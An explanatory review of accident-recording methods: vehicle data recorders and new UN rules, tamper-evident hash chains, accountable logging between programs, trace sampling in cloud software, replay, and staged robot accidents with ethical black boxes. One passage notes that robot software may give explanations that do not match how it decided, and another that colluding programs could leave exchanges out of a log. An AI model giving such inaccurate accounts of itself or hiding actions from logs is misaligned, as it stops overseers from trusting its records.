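An EDR records how a car moved but not whether a person or software was driving. Kreutner and colleagues give the example of someone who receives a speeding fine for a motorway journey on which the car drove itself. To contest the fine, that person needs a record of who was in control, even though there was no crash to trigger a recording.

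UN rules assign this to a separate recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, requires a time-stamped entry when:

- the system starts or stops driving, or asks the driver to take over;
- it begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or a "minimal risk manoeuvre" to stop the car because nobody has taken over;
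- it detects a collision, or the EDR's trigger fires;
- the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

China has its own mandatory standard for such recorders, GB 44497, which took effect in January 2026.

A DSSAD of this type might show that the software took control at 14:02:10 and began an emergency manoeuvre at 14:31:07. An investigator would know that the software was driving and reacted to something, but not what. If the car had instead passed 30 centimetres from a cyclist without reacting, the log would have no entry for that moment.

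In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They include UN Regulation 185. The working group's April guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, keeps the time-stamped entries from earlier rules and includes one for leaving the conditions the system was designed for. It adds continuous motion and sensor data around triggering events such as collisions. A correction to the draft regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

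With those images, an investigator could see the cyclist. Approvals under UN Regulation 185 cannot begin before the end of 2026, because a new UN regulation takes effect at least six months after the UN notifies member countries. There is no field experience with the regulation yet.

The images also depend on a trigger. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper from the vehicle makers' association OICA and the European parts suppliers' association CLEPA, notes that the new regulations base their thresholds on EDR triggering. Wherever that means a delta-v of 8 km/h, driverless cars will have the same gap for pedestrians and cyclists. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed, according to a document list on GlobalAutoRegs. Such a trigger could capture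 a near miss with a cyclist even without any braking, provided that the sensors detected the cyclist.

OICA and CLEPA object that three of the EDR triggers for trucks and buses, including sudden deceleration, are unreliable signs of a crash. They argue that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for a system that has to store detailed data over several months.

Designers also choose between storing what the sensors received and what the software concluded. Kreutner and colleagues argue that raw sensor data are insufficient, because manufacturers keep their algorithms secret and an outsider cannot work out how the software interpreted an image. They want the recorder to store the objects the software recognised, with their positions and speeds. An investigator would still need some raw images to find obstacles that the software missed.

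### Scoring data instead of waiting for a crash

The recorders described so far either save a moment in detail or let it go. Yao and Atkins (2019), in *The Smart Black Box*, proposed a car recorder that grades each moment and gives the more valuable ones more space:

1. Detectors label each frame, meaning the sensor data from one instant, as normal or as one of four events: a car cutting in, hard braking, a cut-in that brings two cars dangerously close, or a crash.
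2. The recorder gives the frame a value between 0 and 1, with higher values for events that are rarer in the driving data.
3. It groups neighbouring frames according to their value and similarity, then decides how strongly to compress each one. Valuable frames keep more detail.
4. When the disk is full, it deletes the least valuable groups first, however recent they are.

Yao and Atkins tested the design on simulated highway traffic and compared it with a recorder that deletes the oldest data first. They report that the compressed images took less space and that image-recognition software could still identify the events of interest. The second result matters for later analysis because they also found that heavy compression can make such software fail on scenes a person can still make out.

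The simulation made the task easier, though, because it supplied the exact position and speed of every nearby car, and the events of interest were the four on the list. It could not show how the method would handle other kinds of events. In principle, the method would preserve them poorly. If the delivery robot used it, the detectors would label the brush with the cyclist as normal driving. The recorder would then compress the frames heavily and delete them early, perhaps sooner than an ordinary recorder with the same disk would.

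Later designs, such as *Smart Black Box 2.0* (2021) and the 2026 serverless system for vehicles, depend less on predefined events because they also score how unusual the data look.

### Protecting records from alteration

A saved record is of little use if someone can change it unnoticed. A log is tamper-evident if such changes leave a trace. Commenting on the American rule, a vehicle technology group from the engineering association IEEE warned that unauthorised people could delete EDR data through a car's diagnostic port.

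One common method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. The same data always give the same fingerprint, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct other data to match. In a chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry and the fingerprint before it. Here is a chain of three entries for the delivery robot's collision with the bollard, with invented four-character fingerprints in place of the usual 64 characters:

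| Entry | Content | Fingerprint covers | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17:42:08, speed 6 km/h | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 17:42:10, bumper contact | Entry 2 and 7c1e | b04d |
| 3 | 17:42:11, robot stopped | Entry 3 and b04d | 39fa |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "no contact". Its fingerprint becomes 5e82, which does not match the stored b04d. The forger can replace b04d with 5e82, but then the fingerprint of entry 3 is wrong, because it was calculated using b04d. If the forger recalculates that fingerprint too, it becomes d617 and the chain is consistent again.

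So the robot must send its latest fingerprint, 39fa, to someone the forger cannot influence. Anyone who later recalculates the chain and gets d617 instead will know that the log has changed. The comparison also reveals a deleted entry. Kreutner and colleagues propose an independent "data trustee" to hold copies of vehicle data, which could also keep the fingerprints.

A hash chain protects entries only once they exist, so it cannot stop a program from writing a false one. Yoon and Shao, in *ADLP* (2019), deal with this problem for vehicles whose software comes from several suppliers. After a car runs a stop sign, the supplier of the sign-recognition program might prefer a log in which the camera never sent an image of the sign. Their Accountable Data Logging Protocol makes each program vouch for what the other sent or received:

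1. The camera program sends an image with a sequence number and a signed fingerprint of both. Only the camera program has the key to make that signature.
2. The recognition program calculates the fingerprint of what it received, signs it and sends it back. Until it does, the camera program sends it no further images.
3. Both programs write an entry containing both signatures to a log server that the protocol assumes to be trustworthy.
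4. If the entries disagree, an auditor checks the signatures to find out which program's entry is false.

Yoon and Shao tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car. Average processor use was 77.2% without logging, 83.2% with simple logging and 88.7% with the protocol. Fingerprinting and signing took about 3 milliseconds per message on each side. The protocol's logs were only 1.1% larger than those from simple logging, because in both cases the receiving program stored a fingerprint instead of a second copy of the image. The model car had processor time to spare, but Yoon and Shao say full-size vehicles with many more sensors need further tests.

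The protocol provably detects any hidden or falsified message between two programs, as long as they are not colluding. Two programs from the same dishonest supplier could still collude to leave an exchange out of the log. The protocol also does not check whether a program interpreted an image correctly.

Yoon and Shao call a log complete if both programs have recorded every message that passed between them. An investigator also needs the log to cover events in the world, which signatures cannot ensure. The delivery robot's brush with the bicycle produced no contact message to sign. The Touran's EDR saved nothing about the pedestrian's death, and a hash chain would only have shown that nobody had deleted any of its records.

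## Controlled tests of tracing methods in software

Testing an EDR in a real crash wrecks a car, but software engineers can make a program fail hundreds of times and check each failure against the logs. They have run most of these tests on web servers and cloud platforms, where one customer's request may pass through dozens of machines.

### How often ordinary logs contain a clue

In *Be Conservative*, Yuan, Park and colleagues (2012) randomly sampled 250 user-reported failures in five widely used programs, including the Apache web server and the PostgreSQL database. In 57% of them, the program had logged nothing related to the failure. Developers typically fixed failures that had a related log message about twice as fast as the rest.

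Many of the missing log messages were avoidable. Of the 142 failures without a log message, 46 involved an error that the program had detected but not logged, and a routine check would have found the error in another 39. Users and developers of the Squid web proxy exchanged 45 rounds of messages about one failure before a developer added a statement that logged a failed connection, which quickly led to the cause. The remaining 57 failures, 23% of the whole sample, gave no sign that a general-purpose check could detect.

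*The Sense of Logging in the Linux Kernel* (2022) summarises a 2010 experiment that triggered faults in three systems, which logged between 35.6% and 42.1% of the resulting failures. *How Bad Can a Bug Get?* (2019) reports much higher figures for OpenStack, a platform for running cloud data centres. The researchers inserted 911 bugs, one at a time, and 480 of them caused failures. A separate program detected failures that OpenStack had not reported by checking whether each command had worked, for example whether a new virtual machine could be reached.

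Depending on the subsystem, OpenStack logged a serious error in 90% to 100% of failures where it immediately returned an error to the user, and in 67% to 96% of failures where it never returned one. The logs were therefore least complete for the failures that users were least likely to notice. These percentages depend on the mix of bugs, which the researchers based on past OpenStack bugs.

In *L4*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) reviewed 428 failures in training large language models on a cloud company's platform. Engineers diagnosed 53.9% from the training logs alone and 36.0% from the logs together with other data, such as network measurements. The logs didn't help with the other 10.1%. When a whole machine failed, engineers usually couldn't retrieve its logs and relied on the absence of its regular "heartbeat" signal. These results do not show that logging has improved since 2012, because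 Yuan and colleagues checked whether a log message existed, while Jiang and colleagues recorded which data engineers used.

A useful message can also be hard to find. The logs averaged 16.92 gigabytes per failure, and diagnosis took an average of 34.7 hours. *Demystifying and Extracting Fault-indicating Information from Logs for Failure Diagnosis* (2024) found that, on average, only 1.7% of log messages contained information pointing to the fault. Filtering by severity would have lost some of these messages. In a sample of 100 training failures, 22% of them were labeled "info" or "debug", which programmers use for routine matters.

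### Placing log statements automatically

Yuan and colleagues built a tool, Errlog, to fill the avoidable gaps. It searches a program's source code for places where standard kinds of failure can occur, such as a failed request to the operating system, and adds a log statement if the program doesn't already log the failure. It also identifies conditions that the programmers usually log and adds statements where they forgot to.

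Errlog's statements covered 79% of the 250 failures, compared with 43% for the original logs. This comparison favours Errlog because its search patterns came from the same failures. In a separate test on ten programs, five of them new, Errlog reproduced an average of 84% of the log statements that programmers had written by hand.

The added statements slowed the programs by an average of 1.4%. Errlog limits the slowdown by recording a repeated message only when its count reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which leaves ten entries for 1,000 repeats. Without this rule, the slowdown averaged 9.4% and reached 40% for PostgreSQL.

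Errlog has an optional setting that requires no list of errors and adds a log statement to every branch of the code that the developers' tests never reached. Yuan and colleagues estimate that 21% of the 57 hardest failures passed through such a branch. In PostgreSQL, the setting would add 11,810 statements to the existing 6,234.

Newer tools use language models to write log statements. *AL-Bench* (2025) ran programs containing such statements and found many cases in which the output was redundant or lacked key information. *ReLog* (2026) attributes part of the problem to tools that read the code once without running it. Its own method revises log statements based on their output and judges them by whether they help with debugging.

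Investigators of deliberate misuse need different records, because the software may be working exactly as its programmers intended. Rivera-Ortiz and Pasquale, in *Towards Automated Logging for Forensic-Ready Software Systems*, give the example of Henry, a system administrator who resets an absent manager's password, logs in as the manager and approves Henry's own travel request. Their method has three stages:

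1. A security engineer acts out the misuse while a tool records which parts of the program run.
2. The engineer marks what to log and when, such as any travel request whose status changes to "approved".
3. The tool inserts log statements at the matching places in the program.

The resulting log entry includes the account that approved the request and the network address of the computer. If Henry had used the manager's account to change a salary instead, the inserted statements would not have recorded the change, because nobody had acted out that misuse. The method automates the placement of log statements but still depends on a list of anticipated events. Rivera-Ortiz's 2022 follow-up, *Engineering Forensic-Ready Software Systems Using Automated Logging*, describes a finished tool that had not yet been evaluated.

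### Deciding at the start or the end of a request

A log statement records one moment on one machine. Engineers follow a request across many machines with a trace, which combines the records each machine made while handling the request. Traces take up a lot of storage, so most companies keep only a sample of them.

In head sampling, the system decides at the start of a request whether to trace it, usually at random. This adds little overhead because the machines record nothing for the other requests. Jaeger, a common tracing tool, traces one request in 1,000 by default, so a request that hits a rare failure has a 0.1% chance of being traced. Random selection also fills much of the sample with redundant traces. In a test system cited by *Gleaner* (2026), 24.3% of the paths through the software accounted for 82.3% of the traces.

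In tail sampling, the machines trace every request and send all the data to a central collector. The collector waits, often for 10 to 30 seconds, until the trace seems complete. It can then keep traces that contain errors or long delays. This catches rare failures with a recognisable symptom, but the company pays to transmit and process all the data, most of which it soon deletes.

Combining the two methods still loses some traces that engineers later need. In *Mint*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied Alibaba, a Chinese technology company where one e-commerce system produces about 20 petabytes of traces a day. Over 30 days, 27.17% of the traces that engineers looked up were missing because the sampling had discarded them. In one case, analysts needed particular requests from four days earlier, and nobody could have known at the time which requests they would need.

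*Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) describes the usual choice as "1 or 0", meaning keep the whole trace or none of it, and proposes keeping selected steps instead. Mint, built by Huang and colleagues, separates the pattern that many requests share, such as "add an order for customer …", from the details that differ, such as the customer's number. It stores the pattern for every request but the details only for selected ones. This cut storage to an average of 2.7% of the original volume and network traffic to 4.2%. An engineer can look up any request and see which services handled it, but the details that explain a failure may not have been stored.

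*Enabling Multi-Dimensional Distributed Trace Comparison with Contrast* (2026) notes that tracing systems typically also discard the reason for keeping a trace. An investigator may then be unable to tell whether a trace was chosen at random or kept because it looked abnormal.

### Retroactive sampling

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefit of Hindsight*, started from the observation that writing trace data to a machine's own memory is cheap, while sending and processing the data is expensive. Their system, Hindsight, therefore records everything locally and collects a trace only after a symptom appears:

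1. Each new request receives an identification number, which travels with it.
2. Every machine that handles the request writes detailed data to its own memory under that number.
3. Each machine also stores a "breadcrumb", the address of another machine that handled the request.
4. If the program detects a symptom, such as an error or an unusually slow response, it fires a trigger with the request's number.
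5. A coordinator follows the breadcrumbs from machine to machine and tells each one to set its data aside.
6. These machines send their data to a central store. Data from other requests stay in memory until newer data overwrite them.

Breadcrumbs matter because a trace with a missing piece is of little use. If the machines have too much triggered data to send, they all use the same rule to decide which requests to drop, so the traces they do send are complete.

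Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated application with 93 services, modelled on data from Alibaba. They randomly marked 1% of requests as the rare cases worth catching and raised the load to as many as 14,000 requests a second.

| Method | Rare cases captured in full | Loss of peak speed | Highest network use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | About 1% | Almost none | 1.4 MB/s |
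| Tail sampling | About 100% at 1,000 requests a second, 71% at 2,000, 28% at 3,000 | 14% | 78 MB/s |
| Hindsight | 99–100% at every load | Less than 3.5% | 2.6 MB/s |

Under load, tail sampling's collector became overwhelmed and lost parts of traces. Making the application wait for the collector captured more rare cases but reduced the application's peak speed by 42%. Elastic, a company that sells monitoring software, has since reported changes that cut tail sampling's memory use by up to 65% but roughly doubled its processor time.

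In this test, the software marked the rare cases itself and fired the trigger for each one, so the 99–100% figure measures how reliably Hindsight collects data after a trigger, not how well a program notices failures.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a real symptom as the trigger, an unusually long wait in the queue of a file storage system. When the trigger fired, it also saved the ten preceding requests. The researchers sent ten slow requests that blocked the queue. The trigger fired on a request stuck behind them, and Hindsight saved all ten slow requests along with 17 others. Because the trigger depended only on the length of the wait, it also captured several delays that the researchers had not planned, which they traced to the program pausing to free up memory.

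### The race against overwriting

A 1-gigabyte buffer that fills at 100 megabytes a second holds ten seconds of traces. Hindsight starts deleting old traces when its buffer is 80% full, which leaves eight seconds for the program to detect the symptom and the coordinator to reach every machine involved. The coordinator took less than 13 milliseconds under normal conditions and less than 100 milliseconds when overloaded, so nearly all of the eight seconds is available for detecting the symptom.

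Zhang and colleagues delayed Hindsight's triggers to test how late they could fire before the system lost traces. With a 100-megabyte buffer, Hindsight captured more than 90% of the traces after a delay of three seconds, but fewer than 20% after 6.4 seconds. With 10 megabytes, the share fell from nearly 100% without a delay to 58% after half a second. They estimate that the standard 1-gigabyte buffer holds about a minute of traces in practice.

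Some software failures take longer than that to show. In the OpenStack tests, some bugs left a resource in a faulty state but caused no error until a later command tried to use it. The median delay before the error was between 93 and 168 seconds, depending on the subsystem. At 100 megabytes a second, a buffer would need 16.8 gigabytes to cover 168 seconds, and half of the delayed errors in the slowest subsystem took longer.

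VictoriaMetrics (2026), another monitoring company, built a prototype that keeps the full data on each machine's disk, which can hold more than memory, and sends the central collector only 33 bytes about each step of a request. These contain the request's number, start and end times, and a status code. The collector decides which traces to keep, and the machines then send the full data for those. In the company's own benchmark, the prototype used about 70% less network traffic than tail sampling and 60–70% less processor time and memory. The collector can only select traces using what the 33 bytes contain, so a request that finishes quickly with a wrong answer looks normal.

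### Adding measurements to running software

The developers of Squid had to change the program's code to get the message they needed. Dynamic instrumentation lets an engineer add a measurement without rebuilding or restarting the program. One common technique works as follows:

1. The engineer chooses a function and the values to record, such as the distance to a cyclist each time the robot plans to pass one.
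2. The tool finds that function in the computer's memory and replaces its first instruction with a jump to a small piece of new code.
3. Whenever the program reaches that point, the new code records the values, carries out the replaced instruction and returns to the function.
4. When the engineer has enough data, the tool restores the original instruction.

The measurement uses no processor time until someone adds it, and then the overhead depends on how often the function runs. If each recording takes a microsecond, recording would use 0.1% of one processor core's time at 1,000 calls a second and the whole core at a million. Measurements built into the program in advance can be much faster. Recording a small event with Hindsight took about 8 nanoseconds, which would use 0.8% of a core at a million events a second.

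A measurement captures only what happens after it is added. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason for recording every request from the beginning, because the events that led to a symptom have passed by the time it appears. Dynamic instrumentation is therefore most useful for failures that recur.

### Recording inputs for replay

Record-and-replay makes it possible to ask new questions about a failure that happened only once. The recorder saves everything that enters the program from outside, and engineers later run the program again on the saved inputs. They can add log statements before the second run, so they do not need to know in advance which internal values will matter. A replay is faithful only if several conditions hold:

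- The recording includes every input that could vary, such as network replies, clock readings and random numbers.
- Parts of the program that ran at the same time interact in the same order as before.
- The program starts from the same state, with the same version, settings and stored data.
- Calculations give identical results. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a different order can change the last digit, and some graphics processors vary the order between runs.

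An AI agent built on a language model adds another varying input, because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A recorder can save each answer and supply it again during replay. This reproduces what the agent's software did with the answers but does not explain why the model gave them.

Yuan and colleagues list three obstacles to using replay in commercial software: the overhead of recording, the privacy of users whose data is recorded, and the difficulty of combining products from different suppliers. Recording the order of simultaneous operations adds especially high overhead. The debugging tool rr, which began at Mozilla, avoids this by running only one thread at a time, so a program that normally keeps eight processor cores busy may take about eight times as long.

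Zhang and colleagues cite a feature of Intel processors that records which instructions a program executes and slows the program by 5–15%. It produces 100 to 200 megabytes of data a second for each core, so eight busy cores would produce about a gigabyte a second. Replaying the program requires its input data as well as the instruction record.

### From servers to robots and vehicles

Some robots produce a manageable amount of data. Hindsight handled more than 200 megabytes a second on each machine, four times the output of the delivery robot that brushed the bicycle. A 1-gigabyte buffer would hold 20 seconds of that robot's data. The same buffer would hold a third of a second of data from the research car, which produces 3.1 gigabytes a second. Storing a minute of the car's data would take 186 gigabytes.

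Breadcrumbs could also link robots. If each robot stored the identities of those nearby, a collision involving one could prompt the others to save their camera footage. But Hindsight's coordinator relied on a fast data-centre network. If a robot loses its mobile connection for a minute, a 30-second buffer will have overwritten the footage before the request arrives.

Timing is a stricter constraint on a robot. For a controller that must finish its calculations every 10 milliseconds, an average slowdown of 3.5% is 0.35 milliseconds. That may be acceptable, but occasional longer delays could make the robot brake late. Hindsight helps by having the program discard trace data instead of waiting when no buffer space is free. A robot built this way would keep to its schedule but might lose its records when its computer is busiest. Dynamic instrumentation has the same timing problem, since an added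 measurement could slow the function that controls the brakes.

Replay can show how the robot's software processed its camera images, as long as the recording includes them. It is much less useful for finding out what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. If engineers replay the encounter with a new version of the software that steers left half a second earlier, the recorded images still come from the original path, and the recorded cyclist does not react to the new one. From that turn on, the engineers need a simulation, and its accuracy is limited by how well it models the cyclist.

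These methods rely on a symptom that the system can detect, which is the hardest part to transfer to autonomous systems. A server can measure its own delays and errors, but the delivery robot detected nothing when it brushed the bicycle, and no buffer in these tests would have kept the data until the complaint arrived. An AI agent can also make mistakes without detecting them, but its records can be much smaller. An agent that reads and writes 100 kilobytes of text a minute produces 144 megabytes a day, so its operator could keep the complete text for months and search it when a customer complains.

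## Staged accidents with robots

Most of the software tests measured whether a system saved the right data. An investigator also has to interpret the data and compare them with what people remember. Researchers in Bristol and Oxford have studied this by having volunteers act out robot accidents. Investigators who did not see the accident then try to explain it using witness statements and data from the robot's recorder.

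### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that all robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They argued that the recorder would be critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that robots without one were unlikely to win public trust.

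An ethical black box is a large ring buffer and, unlike a car's EDR, has no trigger. The record of an accident is therefore kept even if the robot does not detect the accident.

Someone still has to choose what the recorder stores. Winfield's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (Robohub, 2021) describes writing a general recorder program and adapting it to the e-puck, a small wheeled robot. Adapting it requires a list of the data to store and a function that fetches them. Winfield's first list had two motor values, eight infrared readings, the battery level and a code for the robot's current decision. Winfield left out the e-puck's camera and accelerometer, noting that the shorter list "will do for now". Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot interfere with the robot.

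### The draft standard

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published draft 0.1 of an open standard for robots that interact with people. It has three types of record:

- A single metadata record (MD) names the robot, its manufacturer, the recorder and a person responsible for the robot.
- A single "data data" record (DD) gives the number of stored records and the dates and times of the oldest and newest.
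- Robot data records (RD) contain what the robot sensed, did and decided. They fill most of the memory, and only they overwrite one another.

By default, the recorder stores movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten. It stores irregular events, such as a user's command, when they happen. Here is an invented excerpt for a care robot in a kitchen, with the contents in plain words:

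| Record | Time | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| MD | 09:00:00.0 | Robot, manufacturer, recorder version, responsible person |
| DD | 15:20:10.0 | Number of records, times of the oldest and newest |
| RD 5001 | 15:20:00.0 | Camera image: a woman standing on a chair |
| RD 5002 | 15:20:02.0 | Wheels turning, no touch, Wi-Fi disconnected |
| RD 5003 | 15:20:03.4 | Robot's spoken message: "Cannot connect" |
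| RD 5004 | 15:20:04.0 | Wheels turning, no touch, decision 0012 |
| RD 5005 | 15:20:06.0 | Wheels stopped, no touch, decision 0031 |
| RD 5006 | 15:20:08.0 | Wheels stopped, no touch, decision 0031 |
| RD 5007 | 15:20:10.0 | Camera image: the chair on its side, the woman on the floor |

The woman fell between the two images, and the robot stopped between 15:20:04 and 15:20:06. If it bumped the chair at 15:20:05 and the contact lasted half a second, the touch readings before and after would both be blank. Decision 0031 might explain why the robot stopped, but the draft leaves it to the manufacturer or operator to define these codes.

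This coarse timing lets the recorder cover a long period. A sample image in the draft is 307,200 bytes, so storing one every ten seconds takes about 2.7 gigabytes a day. A 32-gigabyte memory card would hold roughly 12 days of images, enough for a complaint that arrives after three days.

The draft leaves much more than the decision codes to the manufacturer. The only required items in a robot data record are its size, the date and time, the robot's own clock reading and a checksum. Every field for sensors, movements and decisions is optional, so on a strict reading a recorder could comply while storing nothing about what the robot did. The draft has no standard field for the robot's position in the room, although *Robot Accident Investigation* had earlier called for one. A manufacturer could record the position in one of the 99 fields reserved for its own use. The checksum reveals accidental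 damage to the record, but a forger could recalculate it.

Winfield (2022) promises further versions of *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, calling this one incomplete because it specifies only the data and their format. By then the team had also built a recorder for MiRo, another small robot.

### A fall at home

The first staged accident concerns an elderly woman called Rose, who lives alone with a robot that should call for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her on the floor. The robot is wandering about and has not raised the alarm.

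*Robot Accident Investigation* described a fictional investigation of this case before anyone acted it out. Rose remembers slipping off a chair. The log has no entry for her fall because the robot never detected it, but it does show that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub and that its camera data contained errors. The cleaner mentions wiping the whole robot with disinfectant every week, and the investigators conclude that this almost certainly damaged the sensors. No designer had listed disinfectant as something to record. The log still contained the resulting camera errors, but the investigators needed the cleaner's account to explain them. Because the researchers invented both the log and the testimony, the case illustrates how an investigation might go but is not evidence that one would succeed.

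In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) planned to stage the accident with an actor playing Rose. A neighbour and a paramedic who knew nothing of the accident in advance would find her. The pandemic then closed the laboratory, so the team tried out the witness's part online. In *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021) interviewed 22 people without degrees in robotics or medicine. Each played the neighbour while a researcher narrated the story and showed drawings. Participants could do whatever they liked on finding Rose, and the researcher, playing the home's manager, later asked what they had seen. They engaged with the story and showed no signs of distress. The exercise tested a way of collecting testimony, but there was no recorder, so it could not show how testimony compares with a log.

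The team staged the accident in April 2022 with a humanoid Pepper robot. Five colleagues played Rose (renamed Ross), the neighbour, the paramedic, the cleaner and the manager. Only the man playing Ross knew the whole plot. Two investigators from Oxford inspected the scene, questioned everyone and read the log. According to Winfield, they correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, although the testimony was "not always reliable". Winfield withheld the details so that the team could use the scenario again.

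They did so in July 2022, with five volunteers and two investigators, one an expert in accident investigation and the other in robot safety. RoboTIPS (2025), the project's news page, reports that the investigators also identified the robot's role correctly. It announced a full report, but the project's page of *publications and useful links*, which runs to 2025, lists no paper devoted to the accident. The public accounts therefore omit the evidence behind the investigators' success, including which witness was wrong and whether the mistake came to light through the log or another witness.

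### A toy dog with a virus

The second case, in June 2023, involved psychological harm. In the scenario, a young girl's attachment to her robotic dog becomes an addiction and a source of stress, partly because a software virus changes the dog's behaviour. The team staged only the investigation, for ethical and practical reasons. RoboTIPS thanks eleven people for taking part in the event and its dress rehearsal but doesn't list their roles. The investigators used the testimony and the recorder's data to find the cause of the dog's misbehaviour.

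In principle, a virus is a good test of a recorder because it can change what a robot does without tripping any sensor. However, RoboTIPS does not describe the data, so it is unclear whether the log pointed to the virus or only showed odd behaviour that someone had to explain. A recorder in the dog could show how often the girl played with it, but evidence of her distress would have to come from witnesses.

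Witnesses may describe a social robot as if it were alive. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues (2025) report in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* that investigators in the project expected people to use words such as "shy", which nobody would say of an aircraft's control system. A log can help investigators work out what the robot did. It might show, for example, that a "shy" robot stopped a metre away from anyone who approached.

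Some robots can also explain their actions in words. Salvini and colleagues advise investigators not to take these explanations at face value, because software may generate an explanation afterwards that doesn't match how it made the decision. The draft standard suggests using the recorder to help a robot answer "Why did you just do that?", but notes that letting a robot read its own recorder breaks the rule that data flow only one way.

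### The exoskeleton accident

The team had planned a third accident with an autonomous vehicle, but in February 2024 it instead staged one with a powered exoskeleton, a frame worn on the arms that helps a worker lift boxes. The exoskeleton is less autonomous than a care robot because it responds to the wearer's muscles. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives by far the fullest account of any of the cases.

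Six volunteers played Paul, who wears the exoskeleton; Mike, a co-worker who supervises him; a second supervisor; a senior manager; a paramedic; and the manufacturer's expert. They improvised their lines, and all except Paul knew only their own part. In the scenario, Paul and Mike argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Paul then goes back to work alone, and a box drops on his face.

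The recorder stored 12 values once a second. Six were readings from sensors on Paul's upper-arm muscles and the resulting motor commands. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow joint. Two investigators inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then examined the log.

| Question | Accounts in the scenario | Log | Investigators' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike says yes, on purpose; Paul denies it | No arm movement at the time; muscle data missing | Perhaps not, with low confidence |
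| Why did the box fall? | Paul says the exoskeleton stopped responding; the manager suspects that Paul was upset and made a wrong movement | All values drop to zero | The power failed, with high confidence |
| Why was Paul alone? | Paul ignored advice to take a break and did not wait for a new supervisor | No relevant data | Paul broke the safety rules |

The log was most useful for the second question, where it supported Paul against the manager. The paramedic's difficulty in moving Paul's stiff arm was also consistent with a power failure. All the information about the argument, the manager's advice and the missing supervisor came from people.

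Nobody had designed the recorder to capture a fight. None of its 12 values shows contact with another person, and a shove that lasts half a second can fall between two readings. Paul could also have pushed Mike by leaning forward with stiff arms, which would barely move the elbows. Although the researchers had written the scuffle into the story, it was an unanticipated event for the recorder, and the investigators could not determine what had happened.

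A minor, unscripted fault on the day also kept the muscle data out of the log, and Winfield and colleagues give this as the reason for the doubt about the push. The investigators noticed the gap and recommended an alarm to warn the wearer when the muscle sensors fail. How much doubt remained is a matter of judgement. Another manuscript of the paper by Winfield and colleagues gives the confidence about the scuffle as "reasonable" instead of "low".

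It emerged in the debriefing that a faulty recorder could also produce the zeros that Winfield and colleagues call "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power failure. They propose adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry meaning that the robot is switched on and working. If the heartbeat continued while the other values were zero, investigators would suspect the sensors or the recorder. But this exoskeleton sent its data to a laptop over Bluetooth, and a broken connection would also stop the heartbeat. The laptop would therefore need to log the state of the connection too.

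The investigators found the data hard to interpret without an exoskeleton expert on the team, and wanted a tool that could plot trends or play the recording back as an animation. They also thought they should have read the log before the interviews so they could ask more precise questions. However, they saw a risk in reading it first, because a log is persuasive but records only part of what happened.

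### Accidents written by the recorder's designers

Because the researchers know the true cause, they can check whether the investigators got it right, which is rarely possible after a real accident. Unlike a crash test with dummies, the acting also produces witnesses who misremember, speculate and take sides.

The exoskeleton case shows that even the known cause can be ambiguous. For safety, the team cut the power while the volunteer was not moving a box. The investigators nevertheless concluded that it had failed while Paul, the fictional character, was lifting one, as in the script. The log recorded what the volunteer's equipment did, while the testimony described Paul's accident. In principle, the torque readings could have revealed the discrepancy.

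A bigger weakness is that the same team scripted the accidents and chose what the recorders would store. A complete power failure affects all 12 values, so almost any list of fields would have caught it. A fairer test of unanticipated events would fix the list first and then have outsiders script the accident.

The published experiments also did not include investigators working without a log. Winfield and colleagues conclude that the recorder played a "critical role", which seems right for the power failure, but nobody has measured how often investigators would have reached the same answer from testimony alone. Winfield (2024), in *New paper*, says that Carl Macrae, an authority on accident investigation in aviation and healthcare, led the investigation of all three main accidents, so some of the success may be due to his skill. The care robot pilot, which had different investigators, is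 some evidence against that explanation, but it is a single run.

The team can repeat a scenario, though never exactly, because people improvise and equipment fails. Where there was an accident or enactment, each investigation took place on the same day, while memories were fresh, whereas real investigations take weeks or months.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

RoboTIPS presented its findings at a conference on safe and ethical AI in Paris in February 2025. Its list of publications for that year includes a paper on using data recorders to investigate psychological accidents, but no second draft of the standard.

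*AUDITA* (2026) proposes a successor to the ethical black box for auditing groups of AI software agents that act for different parties. Its record is meant to establish both what happened and how much each party contributed to a harmful outcome, so that insurers and courts could use it as well as safety investigators.

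## Investigations that relied on the system's own logs

Investigators of real accidents have no script to check their findings against, and the log usually belongs to a company that the findings could harm. Between 2018 and 2026, enough detail became public about three car crashes and several incidents involving AI agents to show how people obtained the logs and what they learned from them.

### Tempe: a design fault without an alarm

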